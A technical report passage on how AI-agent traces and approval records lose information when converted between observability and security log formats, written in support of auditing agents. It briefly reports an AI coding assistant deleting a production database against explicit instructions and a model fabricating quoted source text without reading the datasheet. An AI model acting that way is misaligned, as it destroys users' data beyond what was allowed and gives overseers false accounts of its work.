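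How much the mergers matter depends on whether MLflow keeps the original attributes alongside its own, which the reference doesn't cover. If it does keep them, the mergers affect only the display and searches by MLflow's fields, and an auditor can still look up Laminar's original label. If it doesn't, anyone who has only MLflow's copy can't recover the distinction. A company can find out by sending MLflow a single span labeled HUMAN_EVALUATOR and exporting it. Until then, it would be safer to have the collector also send an unconverted copy of the telemetry to separate storage.

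### Arize's more cautious conversion

Arize AX, the company's commercial monitoring product, converts OpenTelemetry spans to OpenInference when they arrive. Arize publishes three rules for this conversion. The product adds OpenInference attributes but never removes the original "gen_ai" ones. If a span already has an OpenInference value, the product keeps that value and discards the converted one. If the product doesn't recognize the operation name, it leaves the span kind unset.

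Arize keeps the original attributes when it converts a trace, so most of the distinctions it merges can be recovered. Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds*, which contains the full mapping, shows that "create_agent" and "invoke_agent" both become AGENT, as they do in MLflow. An auditor can still tell them apart by the original operation name. However, Arize promises to keep only attributes whose names begin with "gen_ai", so a company should test whether its own approval field also survives. An auditor who receives an export with only the OpenInference columns won't have the original attributes.

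Leaving unfamiliar operations unclassified is a good rule while the conventions are changing. Wang lists "plan" among the operations in the new OpenTelemetry repository, but Arize has no rule for it. A planning span would therefore appear in Arize AX with a blank icon, so a reader can at least see that something is missing.

If the operation name is missing, though, Arize guesses the span's type from other attributes. It labels a span TOOL if it has a tool's name or a tool call's identifier, and LLM if it has a requested model. These guesses will usually be right, but OpenTelemetry also asks developers to put the requested model on agent spans when it is available. If a faulty program leaves out the operation name, Arize could label a whole agent run as a single model call.

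The guess could also distort approval records. Suppose a company writes its own span for each approval request and includes the name of the tool the agent wants to use. Arize leaves the span unclassified if it has a custom operation name, such as "request_approval", but labels it TOOL if it has no operation name. A refused request with no operation name would then look like a tool call, although the tool never ran. Arize doesn't describe any mark that distinguishes a guessed kind from a recorded one, so a reader would have to notice that the original operation name is missing.

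Arize's rule of keeping existing values can hide a conflict. A program might set the OpenInference model name to "support-bot", the company's nickname for the model, while the OpenTelemetry attribute has the model's real name. Arize keeps "support-bot" in the OpenInference field. Both names are still on the span, but nobody will notice the mismatch unless they compare them. Phoenix, another Arize product, has converted OpenTelemetry spans automatically since version 15.10.0 and uses the same order of precedence.

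Arize keeps both model names. It puts the requested model in the model field and the responding model in the output, along with the response's identifier. An auditor can compare the two names even without the original attributes.

Arize is also careful when a source field can hold several values and the target field only one. A program can ask a model for two alternative answers, and OpenTelemetry records why each one ended, for example "stop" for a finished answer and "length" for one that reached the length limit. OpenInference has room for only one reason, so Arize writes none. This avoids a false statement, but the empty field could also mean that the program never recorded a reason.

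Arize converts both Vertex AI and Gemini to "google" in the provider field. Because their prices can differ, Arize goes back to the original attribute and derives a separate, more detailed provider for calculating costs. A vendor could also use two fields for approvals, with a simple "approved" for the dashboard and a second field for the kind of approver.

Arize's converted fields don't distinguish Gemini from an unidentified Google service. OpenTelemetry has one value for Gemini and another, "gcp.gen_ai", that developers may use when they don't know which Google service handled the request. Arize converts both to the provider "google" with no system name, so only the original attribute shows the difference.

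### A pilot comparison of six vendor formats

MLflow's and Arize's tables show what happens to facts in the source trace during conversion. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, asked how much of an agent's decision an investigator could reconstruct from different vendors' traces before any conversion.

The pilot, from May 2026, covers seven properties of a decision: its inputs, the policy behind it, the operator's identity, the scope of the agent's authorization, the model's reasoning, the action, and the state of the system afterwards. For each of six vendor formats, Solozobov used one hand-made example that comes with the Decision Trace Reconstructor, an open-source program Solozobov also developed. An adapter for each format converts the example into a common schema. The program then rates each property as full, partial, missing, or hidden (the information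 exists but outsiders can't inspect it). Solozobov was the only annotator.

| Property | AWS Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | full | full | full | full | full | partial |
| Policy | full | full | missing | full | missing | missing |
| Operator identity | full | full | full | full | full | missing |
| Authorization | full | full | full | full | missing | full |
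| Reasoning | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Action | full | full | full | full | full | full |
| State afterwards | full | missing | full | full | missing | partial |
| Completeness | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI applications to connect to tools and data. The OpenTelemetry column represents Google's Vertex Agent Engine, which exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format.

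An investigator could recover the action from all six examples, the policy from three, and the model's reasoning from none. Authorization was missing only from the OpenTelemetry example, which fits with OpenTelemetry's attribute list having no entry for it.

The completeness scores are much less informative than the individual ratings. A full property counts as 1 and a partial one as 0.5, so a single property can move a score by 14 percentage points. OpenTelemetry and MCP have the same score, but the OpenTelemetry example identifies the operator and lacks the authorization, while the reverse is true of the MCP example. An investigator determining who was responsible would much rather have one than the other, depending on the case.

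The seven properties do not include the kind of approver, so even a perfect score would not show whether a person or a rule had allowed the action.

The pilot also can't show why a property is missing. If authorization is absent from the OpenTelemetry result, the format may have no place for it, the adapter may have no rule to extract it, or whoever wrote the example may have left it out. Each format has only one adapter and one example, so all three change together from column to column. Solozobov acknowledges this and attributes the differences to the combination of format, adapter and example.

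A rating can depend heavily on the example chosen. Bedrock's policy rating is "full" because its example includes a step that names the active policy, "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, the rating would have been "missing", even with the same Amazon product and adapter. Similarly, a real company could get a better rating than the OpenTelemetry example by adding its own authorization attribute to its traces.

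A researcher could separate these effects by running many real traces from one vendor through one adapter, then running the same traces through a second. Solozobov plans a larger study with 20 to 50 real traces per format and two annotators, which should show how much one vendor's traces differ from each other. The study would also need a second adapter to measure the effect of the mapping.

Solozobov already has a small comparison of that kind. One of two additional columns in the pilot covers the Operational Evidence Plane, Solozobov's own design for a system that records the evidence an investigator needs. Its example scored 85.7% with a mapping made for it. Solozobov also ran the example with the program's default mapping, but put that result only in the accompanying data. The difference between the two results would be more useful than the 85.7%, because only the mapping changes.

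The other additional column is a reconstruction of a real incident. In July 2025 an AI coding assistant on Replit, a software development platform, deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov had no access to Replit's logs and worked from the incident's entry in a public database run by the OECD. The column has four parts: the user's prompt, the model's reasoning (marked as hidden), the command that deleted the database, and the deletion itself. The timestamps are placeholders.

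The Replit column scored 42.9%, with the policy and the authorization both missing. The score measures how much the public knows about the incident, not how well Replit keeps records, since Replit's own logs may well contain more. The program rates the operator's identity "full" even though the four parts contain little about the operator beyond a prompt, which suggests a fairly low bar for that property.

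Solozobov released the files and a script that regenerates the published tables, so anyone can check them for arithmetic errors. A second annotator would still need to judge whether the ratings make sense. For now, the pilot is good evidence that a trace can record an action in full while omitting the authority behind it, but it is not a sound basis for choosing between vendors.

### Reasoning lost in a gateway

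A conversion can also remove information before the agent's software writes a trace. Many companies send requests to AI models through a gateway, a program that gives access to several providers and translates between their formats.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) reports such a loss at the chipmaker Infineon, during tests of an agent that extracts values from electronic component datasheets. The agent sent its requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through a gateway address designed for Anthropic's format. The gateway translated them into an older type of OpenAI request and, in the process, discarded the reasoning output that came back. The agent finished its work and passed the accuracy check, but its reasoning trace was empty and no error appeared.

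When Ye and Lin switched to OpenAI's own interface for the model, they received summaries of the reasoning. The model and the task were the same, so the problem was in the translation. They describe this as a finding about one gateway at one time and don't report how many runs the problem affected.

An empty reasoning trace is hard to interpret because the model may not have produced any reasoning, the provider may have withheld it, or something in between may have discarded it. The gateway acted before the agent's software recorded anything, so the source record lacks the reasoning too.

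Ye and Lin found six compatibility failures on this gateway. Four were obvious, such as a PDF that was rejected with an error on every attempt. One of the two silent failures changed what the agent did. The agent's requests included a setting that required the final answer to follow a certain format. With Anthropic's models, the setting applied only to the last step. On the system that ran Qwen, an open-weights model, it applied from the first word of every response, which prevented the model from calling any tools. Qwen therefore never opened the datasheet. It still gave correct values, but it made up the source text it quoted.

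In that case the log accurately showed no tool calls, and a person found the problem by reading it. An accuracy check alone would have passed the run.

Token counts might reveal a loss like the one with GPT-5.1. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning. If the gateway passes on that number but drops the text, a count of 800 next to an empty trace shows that the model produced reasoning. Arize AX would keep the count as an original attribute. MLflow's tables have no rule for it, so an auditor who has only MLflow's converted fields would not see the discrepancy.

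## Converting agent events into security logs

Developers have their own monitoring product, but a company's security team usually works in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many products and searches them for signs of an attack. Suppose an attacker steals Ortiz's password, signs in, and tells a coding agent to copy the customer table. The sign-in service, the agent and the database each log part of the attack, but one may store Ortiz's name under "user", another under "principal" and the third under "account". If the SIEM converts all three logs to one schema, an analyst can find all three parts with a single search for Ortiz.

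AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* points out that without a common schema, engineers spend their time writing a converter for each product instead of improving attack detection. But a schema designed for catching intruders mostly has fields for accounts, network addresses and files. It may have no field for an ordinary approval, because that isn't a sign of an attack.

### How OCSF is built

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open-source schema for security logs and has been a Linux Foundation project since November 2024. Every event belongs to one class, which determines its fields, and every class belongs to one category (Agbabian, 2024). For example, class 6003, API Activity, covers requests from one program to another and belongs to category 6, Application Activity.

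Each class also has a numbered list of activities. OCSF combines the class and activity numbers into a type number, so activity 1 in class 6003 has the type 600301. Software can search these numbers quickly and doesn't depend on how a vendor spells a name, but a wrong digit can label an event as a different kind.

OCSF uses profiles for information that matters in many event classes. A profile is a set of extra fields that a converter can add to an event. The Host profile, for instance, adds the device, process and user to a network event. According to Splunk's *Elevating Security*, an analyst can also search by profile to find every event with the Host fields, whatever its class.

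OCSF has more than 80 classes, but none for a decision to allow a single action. In lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party copy of the definitions, the class with the closest name is Authorize Session, which reports the privileges a user receives in a new session.

Version 1.8.0, from March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. It has one field for the model and another for the context of a message, such as the protocol and the sender's role. lmodel lists only three classes that can use the profile: API Activity, Datastore Activity and Process Activity. The profile helps an analyst identify which model took part in a request, but neither field is meant to record who allowed the request.

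OCSF isn't yet an international standard. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations body, has had a work item on vendor-neutral security schemas since 2019. AWS wrote in March 2026 that ITU member states had backed OCSF and that ratification was due by June. But the ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) does not list the OCSF draft among the texts that the responsible study group approved or advanced in June. In August the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision (ITU, *X.icd-schemas*, 2026) to align the draft with OCSF 1.9.0 and repair its catalogue of event classes. Russia submitted a paper on "critical issues" in the draft, but only registered users can read it (ITU, 2026). The study group's next full meeting is in January 2027, so approval before then is unlikely.

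### OWASP's mapping of tool calls

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has an Agent Observability Standard (AOS) with rules for converting agent events to OCSF. *AOS tracing with OCSF* puts tool calls in API Activity, which makes sense because an agent usually calls a tool by sending a request to another program.

The table below takes the main fields from OWASP's first sample event, in which a customer service agent looks up a customer in a database. None of OWASP's samples contains an approval, so the table adds an invented one by Ortiz.

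| OCSF field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| class_uid | 6003 (API Activity) | OWASP's sample |
| actor.user.name | CustomerServiceAgent | OWASP's sample |
| actor.user.type | AI Agent | OWASP's sample |
| api.operation | tools/call | OWASP's sample |
| unmapped.aos.tool_call.name | database_query | OWASP's sample |
| authorizations: decision | approved | added |
| authorizations: policy | customer-data-access | added |
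| unmapped.approval.approver | Ortiz | added |
| unmapped.approval.approver_kind | person | added |

The decision and the policy go in the standard authorizations field, which the security vendor Query describes in *API Activity* as holding the outcome of an authorization and any associated policies. The approver has no standard field, so Ortiz's name and the approver kind go under "unmapped", where OWASP already puts the tool's arguments, the session and the model.

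Putting Ortiz in actor.user instead would make it look as if Ortiz had run the query. OWASP reserves that field for the agent and labels it "AI Agent", which distinguishes agents from people, but the samples have no field for the person the agent is working for. The only reference to that person is a line in the agent's reasoning, "User requested customer information", which doesn't identify the user. If an attacker used Ortiz's account to direct this agent, an analyst who searched for Ortiz would find the sign-in but not the agent's database query.

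The samples also misuse the activity number by giving activity 1 three names, "Agent Tool Use", "Tool Execution" and "Agent Request". Under OCSF's rules, a custom name belongs with the number 99, "Other". API Activity covers requests to create, read, update or delete something, and 1 appears to be the number for "create". A SIEM that relies on the number would count the customer lookup, which only reads data, as the creation of a record.

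### A wrong class number in Joch

Joch is a small open-source project for managing groups of agents under a company's policies. Unlike OWASP, it exports approvals. Joch's *OCSF Mapping* has a table with 14 rows of events and maps 12 of them to one class, which Joch calls Application Activity and numbers 8001. Those 12 rows include policy denials, exceeded budgets, changes of provider, and approval requests, grants and refusals.

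In OCSF, class 8001 is Drone Flights Activity, which covers the activity of unmanned aircraft. Tenzir's *Drone Flights Activity* and Query's *Drone Flights Activity* both reproduce this definition. Application Activity is the name of category 6, not of a class.

In Joch's sample event, an agent called "support-triage" tried to create a ticket in Zendesk, a customer support system, and a policy blocked it because nobody had approved the action.

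| Field | What Joch means | What the number means in OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Category 8 | Application Activity | Unmanned Systems |
| Class 8001 | Application Activity | Drone Flights Activity |
| Type 800103 | Other | activity 3, apparently undefined for drone flights |
| Status 1 | Success | probably "Undeclared", a drone's operational status |

lmodel's *Enum* lists only Unknown, Capture, Record and Other as activity values. Since OCSF always numbers Unknown 0 and Other 99, Capture and Record are presumably 1 and 2. The status values in lmodel's copy describe the aircraft and include "Emergency" and a failure of the aircraft's identification system.

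A SIEM that displays the names in Joch's record will show the event as "Application Activity", and nothing will look wrong, but one that looks up the numbers will show the blocked Zendesk ticket as a drone flight. An analyst who filters for category 6 to review what applications did will not find the event, and a SIEM that checks records against the schema might reject it because it lacks the fields required for drone events.

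Joch's sample declares version 1.2.0 of the schema, which may be older than the drone class. If so, a SIEM using that version would find no class 8001. The number still wouldn't mean Application Activity, which is already category 6 in OWASP's samples for version 1.0.0.

Joch's other numbers also need checking. It maps changes in an agent's list of components to "Process Activity 1003", but the example in NuGet's *Ocsf.Schema 1.9.0* gives a process launch the type 100701, which suggests that Process Activity is class 1007. That example gives the class as 107, although the package is meant to help programmers write valid OCSF records. Mistakes like these are easy to make and hard to spot by eye, but a program could catch most of them by comparing each number and name with the published list.

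The status would be misleading even with the right class. Joch marks the denial "Success", presumably because the policy engine worked correctly. Someone who reads only the status could conclude that the agent created the ticket. The denial appears only in Joch's own custom tag and in the message text.

Joch does preserve something that many other formats leave out. The record contains the policy's version as well as its name: "v3" of "external-send-requires-approval".

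A company that uses Joch can correct the classes itself, because Joch lets operators override them. It would probably also have to add the new class to the list of classes that Joch exports. Records already in the SIEM would keep the number 8001, so a search that covers records from before and after the change would need to include both class numbers.

### Microsoft Sentinel's agent schema

Microsoft Sentinel is a widely used SIEM with its own family of schemas, including one for agent events. Version 0.1.0 of the agent schema has separate fields for agents and people. Microsoft defines the most relevant fields as follows.

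| Fact | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that started the event | SrcAgentId, SrcAgentName | recommended |
| Agent that received the request | TargetAgentId, TargetAgentName | optional |
| User | ActorUserId, ActorUsername | optional |
| Tool | ToolId, ToolName | optional |
| Event type in the source's own words | EventOriginalType | optional |
| Anything without a field | AdditionalFields | optional |

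Sentinel separates the agent from the user, which improves on OWASP's samples but makes it easy to convert them incorrectly. A converter that copies OWASP's actor.user into Sentinel's ActorUsername, the field it appears to match, will record "CustomerServiceAgent" as the user, and the agent will seem to have acted on its own behalf.

The mandatory fields cover only the number of events, their times, the product and the schema. A record can therefore be valid without identifying any agent or user.

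Microsoft also chose not to enforce a list of event types, because agents can perform many kinds of actions and the field is changing quickly. This avoids forcing an unfamiliar event into the wrong type, as Joch does. But different sources can then give the same event different types. One vendor might write "tool_decision" and another "approval_granted", and Sentinel would accept both.

The schema has no field for an approval, an approver or a policy, so those facts would have to go into AdditionalFields. Tenzir's *Map to ASIM*, a guide to converting data into Sentinel's schemas, includes a step for preserving unmapped source fields, but whoever writes the converter chooses the names inside AdditionalFields.

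### How OCSF limits losses

OCSF has several ways to keep information that doesn't fit. A field with a fixed list of values normally has 0 for "Unknown" and 99 for "Other". A converter should use Unknown when the source has no value, and Other when the source has a value that isn't on the list. With Other, it must also write the original value in a neighboring text field. Suppose OCSF had an approver-type field that listed only "person" and "rule". A converter that received "automated_reviewer" would write 99 in that field and "automated_reviewer" in the text field, so an analyst could see what the source had recorded.

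Unknown (0) is less reliable than Other because it is also the default for required fields with fixed lists of values. A converter may write 0 because the source recorded no value or because the converter's developer forgot to write a rule. Agbabian's rules require the neighboring text only for Other, so a 0 can arrive with no explanation.

OCSF keeps an event's original time as text, exactly as the source wrote it, alongside the converted time. This would help an auditor who needs to know whether an approval came before or after an action and suspects that the converter corrected only one of the two clocks. An event can also carry the source's complete record in the `raw_data` field and any leftover fields under `unmapped`. Recent definitions also include an object that describes the mapping used to produce the event, which could help an auditor find every record that a faulty converter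 wrote.

These fields preserve a fact only if the next program keeps them. Google's security platform converts OCSF events into another schema. Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF* lists raw_data as "newly mapped" in an entry later than 3 November 2025. Before that, the converter apparently had no rule for raw_data, so analysts at a company that followed OCSF's advice and saved every source record there would not have found those records among the converted fields in Google's product. The converter now splits raw_data into separate entries, each named after its position in the original record.

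### Searching for approvals by a person

An auditor looking for actions that people approved needs a search that excludes approvals by rules and automated reviewers and works for every product that sends logs to the SIEM. None of these mappings supports that search with standard fields.

| Mapping | Selecting approvals | Selecting those by people |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's, to OCSF | possible if the converter fills authorizations | only with private fields under "unmapped" |
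| Joch's, to OCSF | by message text, or by tags that Joch doesn't document | not with any documented field |
| Microsoft Sentinel | by each source's own event type | only with private fields in AdditionalFields |

Joch comes closest to having a field for the approver, since its records can contain an "operator identity" in actor.user. But Joch doesn't specify whether the operator of an approval event is the person who answered the request or the person who runs the agent. Its only sample of a decision, the Zendesk denial, omits the field.

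The search is possible in Sentinel if the converter copies the source's fields into AdditionalFields. For a company that uses Codex and Claude Code, it might look like this:

```
_Im_AgentEvent
| where EventOriginalType == "tool_decision"
| where AdditionalFields.decision in
    ("approved", "approved_for_session", "accept")
| where AdditionalFields.source in
    ("user", "user_temporary", "user_permanent")
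```

Whoever writes this has to know both products' vocabularies, which a common schema is supposed to make unnecessary. The ambiguities in those vocabularies would also carry over, so it would count some Claude Code calls that no person reviewed and miss every approval in Gemini CLI, which has no source field.

A simpler search can miss events without warning. Suppose people approved 40 tool calls in Codex and 25 in Claude Code last week. An analyst who knows only Codex's vocabulary searches for the source "user" and gets 40 results instead of 65.

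The coarse class in Joch's table does no harm to a single, complete record if the finer fields survive. Joch's sample is in the same class as a budget warning, but its tags show that it is a denial, which policy caused it and which tool the agent wanted to use. By the test for what survives a mapping, the rest of the record restores everything the class loses. Splitting approvals into many narrow classes could also do damage, because converters would have more chances to choose the wrong one.

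The argument is weaker for a working SIEM, where the class determines more than an event's label. Agbabian lists storage partitioning and access control among the uses of categories. If a company keeps application events for two years but discards drone events after a week because it owns no drones, it will lose Joch's approvals after a week, along with all their finer fields. An auditor with access only to application events may not be able to open the approvals even during that week.

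Even when the record stays in the SIEM, the finer fields are useful only to people who know they exist. Most analysts and automated alerts start from the class and the standard fields. A tag called "joch.hook.decision" helps Joch's users, but an alert written for OWASP's field names won't check it. As with Google's handling of raw_data, a later converter is more likely to have rules for the standard fields than for private ones.

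OCSF's profiles would be a good way to solve this. An approval profile could add the approver, the approver kind, the policy version and the scope to any class that records an action. A tool call could stay in API Activity and a file deletion in its own class, and one search by profile would find the approvals for both. A company can already define its own approval profile, since OCSF allows extensions. But vendors would have to agree on a shared one before the same search could work on all their logs.

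## Delegation chains and proposed common audit formats

A shared vocabulary matters even more when agents at different companies work on one request, because no single company holds the whole record. Suppose Okafor, a buyer at a furniture maker, asks the company's AI assistant to move a timber delivery to Friday. The assistant passes the request to the timber supplier's agent, which changes the date on the wrong order in the supplier's database, and a workshop runs out of timber.

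| Log | Who appears in it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | Okafor, the assistant | Okafor's request and a call to the supplier's agent |
| The supplier agent's | the assistant, the supplier's agent | the incoming request and a command to change order 5512 |
| The order database's | the supplier's agent | the old date, the new date and the time |

Only the assistant's log contains Okafor's name, and only the database's log proves that the date changed. To connect the two logs, an investigator needs the supplier agent's log and an identifier that both companies recorded for the request. Without the identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time, which fails if two buyers asked for changes in the same minute.

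Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar dispute. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight, the request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. Without records that link the three agents, the user can't tell which one made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

### How OAuth records a chain of actors

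OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a person at another service without knowing the person's password. An authorization server gives the program a token, typically a signed set of statements called claims, and the program shows the token to the service. In January 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), which added a way to trade one token for another.

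In the timber example, the assistant sends the authorization server a token for Okafor and a second token for itself. It gets back a new token with Okafor as the subject and the assistant as the actor. The supplier's agent then makes a similar exchange, assuming that the supplier's authorization server trusts the furniture maker's. The final token would contain these claims:

```
{
  "sub": "okafor",
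  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" claim identifies the person the agents act for. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor. In a longer chain, the earliest actor would be nested deepest.

RFC 8693 requires a service to decide on access using only the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". This is a sensible rule for access control, since the database has to check whether the supplier's agent may change orders for Okafor, and the route the request took shouldn't give the agent extra rights.

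The rule has a drawback for audits, because nothing fails when the earlier actors are wrong or missing. If the supplier's authorization server leaves the assistant out of the new token, the database accepts the token and changes the date as usual. Engineers might not discover the omission until someone investigates, though they would soon notice a missing permission.

The reader also has to trust the last server's record of the earlier steps, because that server signs the whole token. An IETF draft on "actor receipts" would add a signed receipt for each step, so the reader could check which server added which actor.

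RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token contains only the subject. The database would then receive a token that identifies "okafor" but none of the agents.

Some steps may not use OAuth. If the supplier's agent opens the database with an ordinary API key, the database never receives the token or its list of actors. Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying to Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on chains where one or more steps use API keys, cookies or a company's own session tokens.

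### What a single user field does to the chain

Many log schemas have one field for the user. A converter that receives the token above has to choose one of its three names.

| Claim copied | User field | What an auditor would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level "sub" | okafor | Okafor edited the supplier's database |
| Outer "act" | supplier-agent | The supplier changed the date on its own initiative |
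| Inner "act" | assistant | The assistant edited the database directly |

All three names are correct parts of the chain, but each is misleading by itself. If the supplier's agent makes 300 changes in a month for 40 customers, a converter that copies the outer "act" claim writes "supplier-agent" 300 times. The supplier then can't tell from that field which customer asked for which change.

A list of actors is better than a single field, but a converter can still get the order wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz use a flat list that starts with the user, so the timber example would be "okafor, assistant, supplier-agent". OAuth's nested claims put the most recent actor first. A converter that reads the claims from the outside in without reversing the actors will write "okafor, supplier-agent, assistant", as if the supplier's agent had delegated to the furniture maker's assistant. Kühlewind and Birkholz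 list reconciling the two forms as future work.

Even the top-level "sub" may identify an agent rather than a person. Kühlewind and Birkholz say it should identify the user when the user is a person, but in their sample token it is "agent-42", and the user appears only in the separate list. A converter that copies "sub" into a user field would record people for some sources and agents for others.

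A complete delegation chain also doesn't show that anyone approved an action. Okafor's name at the start means that the agents were using Okafor's authority, but Okafor may never have seen or approved the change to order 5512. If a converter copies the first name in the chain into an "approver" field, the new record will show an approval that the original did not.

### Evidence that records stop at the last agent

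*Auditable Agents* gives an example in which one agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. The paper argues that in most such cases, the immediate executor is easier to record than the people and agents upstream.

The main evidence in *Auditable Agents* comes from Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, and signs the record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But the paper rates it as only partly able to show who was responsible, because its traces contain the immediate executor and the session but not the full upstream chain.

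Aegis is a good test case because its records are otherwise thorough. A program that sits between an agent and its tools can identify the agent making a call, but it can identify who asked that agent only if the agent passes that information on. This assessment covers one system's design, so it doesn't show how often delegation chains are missing from the logs of companies that use agents.

*Auditable Agents* also considers whether an investigator could work out who did what when the logs are missing. One method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text so that an investigator can identify which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but only 21.5% to 24.5% in a test that removed all agent identifiers. Random guessing would be right about 17% to 25% of the time if all the agents wrote equal amounts, so the second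 result is not much use to an investigator. The comparison methods did even worse. The method also recovers only the order of passages in the final text, which doesn't show who delegated to whom.

### Drafts before the IETF

Several common formats for agent audit records have been proposed to the IETF. Besides Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, they include *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), and *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026). All four are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it.

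| Draft | Latest version | Approver | Approver kind | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | 7 September 2026, informational | the user's identifier | "user", which can be a person or an organization | none; relation to OpenTelemetry left for later |
| Sharif | 19 August 2026, intended as a standard | optional pseudonym or role | no separate field | exports to JSON Lines, syslog and CSV |
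| Nelson | 13 June 2026, informational | the user's public key | assumed to be a person | none |
| Sato | 26 August 2026, intended as a standard | identifier on each decision about an escalated request | type on each such decision | from OpenTelemetry to Sato's format |

A fifth draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, has a version dated 31 August 2026. Kühlewind and Birkholz see it as the main candidate for recording dialogue between users and agents, which would include approvals and refusals. They mention a special marker for human decisions, but only as a possible part of the eventual format, so how it will record the kind of approver is still unsettled. They haven't specified how such a record would convert to other schemas.

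In May 2026, Kühlewind circulated a draft charter for an IETF working group on AI agent auditing (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*). The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* page lists the group as still forming.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four kinds of record: conversations with users, actions, delegations, and changes to an agent's permissions. An auditor with all the permission changes in order could work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. In their sample records, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve write access until 10:02 in the same run. The samples are only meant to illustrate the fields, but an auditor who found these two records in a real log would have good reason to suspect that the agent had acted without permission.

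They also suggest a way to protect privacy when a request leaves a company. The furniture maker could replace the list of earlier actors with a meaningless code and keep the key in its own audit store. The supplier wouldn't learn Okafor's name, but an auditor with access to both companies' records could recover it for as long as the furniture maker kept the key.

Sharif's format requires every record to identify the agent but not the person it is working for. A record of an escalation must identify the recipient, but it has no field for whether the recipient is a person or a system. The optional field "human_override" identifies a person, but it is for cases where someone intervened in or overrode an action. It isn't clear whether clicking "Yes" on a prompt counts as intervening.

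The draft also defines some values inconsistently. In the main text, "escalated" means the agent passed the action to a person or to an agent with more authority. In the official registry's list of values, it means only that the action went to a person. A developer who worked from the registry would record another agent's decision as a human one. "Success" also has two meanings. It usually means the action finished as intended, but in a record written before the action, it means only that the action had permission to go ahead. To distinguish them, a converter must also read the field that gives the record's timing.

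Sharif records delegation mainly from the delegating agent's side. That agent's log identifies the agent that receives the task, but the receiving agent's log has no standard field for who sent the task. In the timber example, the supplier's log would have no standard field for the assistant or Okafor.

Sharif gives the most detail about exporting records. The syslog version, for ordinary logging systems, includes the complete original record as text. The CSV version, for spreadsheets, leaves out the optional fields by default, including "human_override". Sharif acknowledges this loss and requires companies to keep the complete records as the authoritative copy. A company could keep the kind of approver in the CSV by adding it to the "action_detail" field, which the CSV version keeps in full.

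In **Nelson**, the user signs a receipt before an agent does anything. The receipt lists the allowed actions, the forbidden actions and the period in which it is valid. An agent that passes work to another agent must issue a further receipt with narrower permissions. Nelson recommends a default limit of three such handoffs before the user has to sign again.

The signature shows that somebody with the user's private key approved the receipt's contents. But a receipt may cover many actions, as a standing approval. A converter that marked each action "approved by a person" would present that standing approval as a series of individual ones, the same mistake as misreading Claude Code's "user_permanent".

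In a section called "Semantic Gap", Nelson notes that what a user authorizes may differ from what the user intends. For example, someone who lets an agent write to a calendar may not mean to let it delete every event. Nelson's partial solution is to run the agent in a sandbox first, record what it tries to use, and ask the user to approve a plain-language summary. The receipt's list of permissions can't contain natural language, because phrases like "manage email" are too vague for a program to enforce. The summary is therefore in effect a conversion of the permissions the program enforces, and it could be wrong.

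In Sato's design, a component outside the agent enforces policy and writes the log. In the May version, each decision on an escalated request includes the approver's type and identifier. The component also produces a signed summary at the end of a session. The fields listed for that summary include the decision and how long it took, but not the approver's type or identifier, so an auditor who receives only the summary can't tell who decided. The full package for outside auditors includes the log entries, which contain this information.

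Later versions of Sato's draft define OpenTelemetry attributes for these events and a processor that turns OpenTelemetry spans into signed records. Sato's is the only one of the four drafts that specifies a conversion from OpenTelemetry, the format many agents already use.

### The approval field in Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) proposes a format with a dedicated field for human approval. The field records whether a person authorized the action, who they were, when they authorized it and what prompt they saw. A separate field holds the results of automated policy checks and the policy version. A third field identifies the agent that requested the work and links to the matching event in that agent's log.

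Recording the prompt is a good idea. If the prompt said "Update delivery date?" without an order number, an investigator would know that Okafor had no chance to notice the wrong order.

The separate fields distinguish people from automated checks, but an automated reviewer and a fixed rule would both go in the policy field, so an auditor would have to tell them apart by name. The approval field also has no place to record how long an approval lasts or what else it covers.

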